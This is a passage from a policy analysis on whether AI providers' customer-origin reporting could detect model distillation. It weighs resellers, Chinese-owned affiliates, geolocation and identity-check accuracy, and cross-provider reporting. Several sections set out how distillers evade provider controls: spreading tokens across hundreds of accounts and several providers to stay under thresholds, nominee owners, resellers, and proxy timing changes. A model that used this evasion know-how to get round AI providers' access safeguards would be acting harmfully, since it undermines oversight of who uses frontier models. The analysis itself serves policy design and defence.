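A customer-level report would have named the people whose accounts the resellers had bought or borrowed. In a triggered report, the provider could also have flagged an account as suspected resale if it sent requests on unrelated subjects at all hours, since such an account may have many users. The report would not have named those users. Their names would have been in the reseller's records, if the reseller kept any.

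### The Singapore affiliates

Origin reporting would have worked best on the affiliates of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, because they apparently bought access openly. An aggregate report that grouped customers by the country of their ultimate parent company would have given officials a total for all Chinese-owned customers in Singapore, though a published version might have omitted the figure if it covered only a few companies.

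A customer-level report would have named every customer, including the affiliates and their parents. A report triggered by Chinese ownership would have named the affiliates and their parents without the other customers, so it is the better choice in this case. A report triggered by volume would have covered an affiliate only if it used enough. A report triggered by suspicion would have covered the Alibaba-linked users whom OpenAI suspended in June, but OpenAI had already told the government about them.

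None of these reports would have shown what the affiliates did with the answers, only which Chinese groups had access.

### The June shutdown

Commerce was worried about a flaw in the safeguards of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and no origin report would have recorded that flaw. Officials could have learned from an aggregate report roughly how much of the models' use came from abroad, and so how disruptive their letter would be. A customer-level report would have identified the foreign companies but not the Canadian employee of a Boston firm. It might have sped up the choice of the trusted organisations in the second letter.

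A triggered report would have contributed nothing. Employing a foreigner is not a sign of distillation or hidden ownership, so a sensible trigger would not have covered it.

### What origin data adds to behavioural detection

Providers already look for distillation in their customers' behaviour, but even a good screen produces many false alarms when most customers are honest. Suppose a provider has 2 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent. Its screen catches 80 percent of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. The 24,000 comes from a real case, and the other figures are invented. The screen flags 19,200 fraudulent accounts and 39,520 honest ones, so about a third of the flagged accounts are fraudulent. BIS allowed $39 for each identity check in its 2024 cloud proposal, and at that rate reviewing all 58,720 flagged accounts would cost about $2.3 million.

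Even if the provider caught every fraudulent account, the 39,520 false alarms would remain, and only 38 percent of the flags would be right. Origin data can help the provider tell which flagged accounts are fraudulent. Suppose the provider checks whether each flagged customer's stated location and owners match its other records. If half of the fraudulent accounts but only 5 percent of the honest ones fail this check (these rates are also invented), then 9,600 fraudulent and 1,976 honest accounts fail both tests, and about five in six of those flags are right.

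The other 9,600 fraudulent accounts pass the origin check, so the provider should use it to decide which accounts to investigate first, not to clear the rest. The improvement also depends on the two tests making different mistakes. Both might wrongly flag a software company with staff in several countries, since its requests arrive around the clock and from places that don't match its address.

Owners' names and registration numbers could also show at sign-up that accounts share an owner, before a suspicious pattern of prompts has had time to build up. This would work only if the customer told the truth.

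IP addresses are less reliable for this purpose than payment cards. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (2026) examined a security proxy for businesses and found that, in every country where people used it heavily, over 90 percent of its traffic came from addresses shared by very large numbers of users. Two accounts with the same address may therefore belong to unrelated users.

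### Joining reports from several providers

Origin data is most useful when a customer splits its use between providers. Suppose a Chinese group has three subsidiaries, and each uses 300 million tokens a quarter at a different provider. With a reporting threshold of 500 million, none of the providers files a report, although the group uses 900 million in total. These figures are invented, but the method is realistic. The group would not have to change models, because CNAS notes that a customer could reach GPT-5.5 through OpenAI, Microsoft or Amazon.

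An authority can add up the three amounts only if it receives records on customers below the threshold. An ordinary triggered report doesn't include them, so the law would need two levels of reporting. Each provider could send a coded entry for the parent of any customer using more than, say, 100 million tokens. The authority would ask for names only when the entries for one parent totaled more than 500 million tokens. All the providers would have to identify the parent the same way, preferably by registration number, because the English spelling of a Chinese company's name can vary.

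The combined figure would still not prove distillation. At the average length implied by Lambert's estimate, 900 million tokens is 36,000 to 96,000 exchanges, which a department of programmers could produce. Someone would have to look at what the accounts were doing, and might have to do so quickly, because Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. If providers filed their entries quarterly, OpenAI might have deleted the relevant logs before the authority noticed the total.

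### How accurately providers can locate customers

To detect a false customer location, a provider has to know where the requests really come from. Commercial databases that match IP addresses to places usually get the country right for ordinary connections. *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) compared four such databases with the known positions of 37,302 connections in 175 countries, and each was wrong about the country less than 1 percent of the time. They were much less accurate within countries, with median errors of 179 to 207 kilometres on mobile networks, but this matters little to a report that gives only the country.

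Even a small error rate produces many false mismatches when a provider has many customers. If the database were wrong about 1 percent of the honest accounts in the earlier example, it would produce nearly 20,000 false mismatches, almost as many as there were fraudulent accounts.

A second test produced lower scores. In *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers*, Marques and Gasser (2026) checked whether the databases' country estimates were physically possible, given that signals cannot travel faster than light does in optical fibre. For example, an address that replies to a computer in Frankfurt within two milliseconds cannot be in Singapore. On 30 June 2026, between 93.6 and 98.7 percent of the estimates were possible for addresses in the older IPv4 format, and between 80.7 and 89.0 percent for those in the newer IPv6 format. A possible estimate can still be wrong, so these figures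 are upper limits on accuracy for the addresses tested. Marques and Gasser work for IPinfo, the database company that came first in their comparison.

The two results are compatible because Marques and Gasser's sample included many routers and hosting networks, which are harder to locate than home connections. Hosting networks are especially relevant to API customers, whose software often runs on rented servers. If a start-up in Jakarta rents a server in Virginia, it would appear to be in the United States even when the database locates the server correctly. A provider that treated every mismatch between a customer's location and its server's as suspicious would flag many ordinary businesses.

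Neither study measured how well providers can locate customers who hide where they are. Nabi and colleagues removed addresses that looked like virtual private networks (VPNs). *SNITCH* (Schwartz, Manor and Otung, 2025) reports that existing tools detect known VPNs with more than 95 percent accuracy, but miss new or private services because they depend on lists. The paper's own method measures delay. If a user in Shanghai connects through a VPN server in Singapore, each request travels roughly 3,800 kilometres further than one from a machine in Singapore. At the network speeds the paper assumes, this adds at least 38 milliseconds to the round trip. The provider can detect the extra time by comparing the connection's delay with that of a connection to a trusted computer near the VPN server.

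This method was up to 93 percent accurate, depending on the region, but it would not expose a typical "transfer station". Such a reseller receives the request and opens its own connection to the provider, so the provider can measure the delay only as far as the reseller's server.

Residential proxies, which send traffic through ordinary people's home connections, are another difficulty. The largest service, Bright Data, has over 72 million home IP addresses in 195 countries. Ali, Yoosuf and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond RTT* that an existing timing method caught 99 percent of proxy connections under normal conditions but only 8 percent once they changed the timing of the traffic. Their replacement let a website catch 98 percent, with false alarms on fewer than 0.2 percent of direct connections. They developed it on Bright Data's network alone and used simulated web browsing as the direct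 traffic, so it might perform differently on API requests.

### How accurate identity checks are

Products that inspect identity documents have done poorly in government tests. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* describes a 2025 trial of seven products by the US Department of Homeland Security. Five accepted too many forgeries to meet the department's minimum standard, and four rejected too many genuine documents. One product rejected almost no genuine documents but accepted 13.8 percent of the forgeries. Another rejected more than 97 percent of genuine documents and still accepted over 10 percent of the forgeries.

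The genuine documents came from Maryland and California, so the trial is weak evidence of how the products would treat a Singapore identity card. Products that compare a selfie with the photograph on a document did better, with ten of 16 meeting the minimum standard.

Errors at this stage can also shut out honest customers. In a General Services Administration study with nearly 4,000 volunteers, one of five identity-checking systems rejected 53.1 percent of genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *GSA equity test shows selfie biometrics effective*. A provider using that system would lose about half of its honest applicants unless it gave them another way to prove who they were.

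These trials tested whether a person was who they claimed to be, which is only part of what an origin report needs. There appears to be no comparable public test of how often a provider can find a business customer's real parent company.

### False identities and nominee owners

A distiller can avoid forgery by paying real people to open accounts with their own documents and selfies. The hard part is finding enough people, and the number needed depends on how much each account can use without attracting attention.

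The three campaigns used an estimated 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Even if the distillers used them all in one quarter, they could have spread them across 300 to 800 accounts without any account exceeding a quarterly threshold of 500 million tokens. They allegedly had about 24,000 accounts. Requiring a different person for every account would therefore have made little difference at that threshold. A threshold of 50 million tokens would raise the number of people needed to between 3,000 and 8,000, but it would also catch many more honest customers.

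Nominee owners, who hold shares in their own names for someone else, can defeat checks on companies. Suppose a Singapore resident holds all the shares in a company for a laboratory in Beijing. The company registration, the shareholder's identity card and the office address could all be genuine, and the report would list the customer as Singaporean. A provider might become suspicious if a company with no visible business spent heavily on a model, or if its money came from an unclear source, which is one of Egan and Heim's warning signs.

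Having to use nominees would at least slow a campaign down. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place. A distiller would need more time and money to replace a company with a registered office and a willing shareholder, especially if the provider checked new companies for the same directors or payment cards.

### Intermediaries

According to CNAS, intermediaries can defeat identity, network and behavioural signals, the three kinds an origin report would contain. Blocking the servers resellers use is impractical because those servers also carry legitimate business traffic and resellers can replace them quickly. But resellers can't hide the prompts, because the model can't answer without them. Inspecting prompts is therefore likely to tell the provider more about customers behind a reseller than any report limited to non-content records would.

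Ansari's September 2026 survey of ways to govern the use of models supports this caution. He rates account identification and location restrictions as deployable now, because providers already offer the necessary technology. He also assesses each measure against developers, deployers, users and people who modify models, at three levels of capability. Both measures were adequate in two of the six situations to which they applied, partly adequate in two and inadequate in two. He concludes that the measures he surveyed are ready for use only against users of low or medium capability, and only if the company running the model cooperates. A well-funded laboratory with a large proxy network is probably more capable than that.

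These ratings are largely one researcher's judgement. A second person checked the readiness scores for seven of the twenty measures and agreed exactly on five. None of the twenty involves tracing a customer's owners, and Ansari says his account identification category falls short of full KYC, so the survey does not show that ownership reporting is technically ready.

### Where customers might go instead

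A reporting duty would drive some customers away, but nobody appears to have measured how many. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies offers a rough comparison, since employees at several such companies reportedly used Claude anyway. A reporting duty would probably drive away fewer customers than a ban, because those who answer truthfully keep their access.

If the duty applied to every American company that sells access, customers could not escape it by moving to a cloud platform. Congress could do much less about customers moving to unauthorised resellers, and such a move would leave the authority with worse information than before. An affiliate that now buys from OpenAI under its own name would disappear from the records, and its requests would arrive through someone else's account.

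Customers could also switch to an open-weight model, as Cato warned. Ansari points out that a provider's controls become ineffective when users run models on their own hardware. For a Chinese-owned company with a help desk, switching might make little difference. The American provider would lose a sale, and the authority would no longer see a harmless customer. A distiller would lose more by switching, because it wants answers from a model stronger than its own.

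However, the open models may themselves contain abilities taken from American ones. CNAS warns that once one Chinese developer has copied an American model's abilities, others can freely distil them from that developer's model. These later developers would not need an account with an American provider, so an origin report could identify only the first developer.
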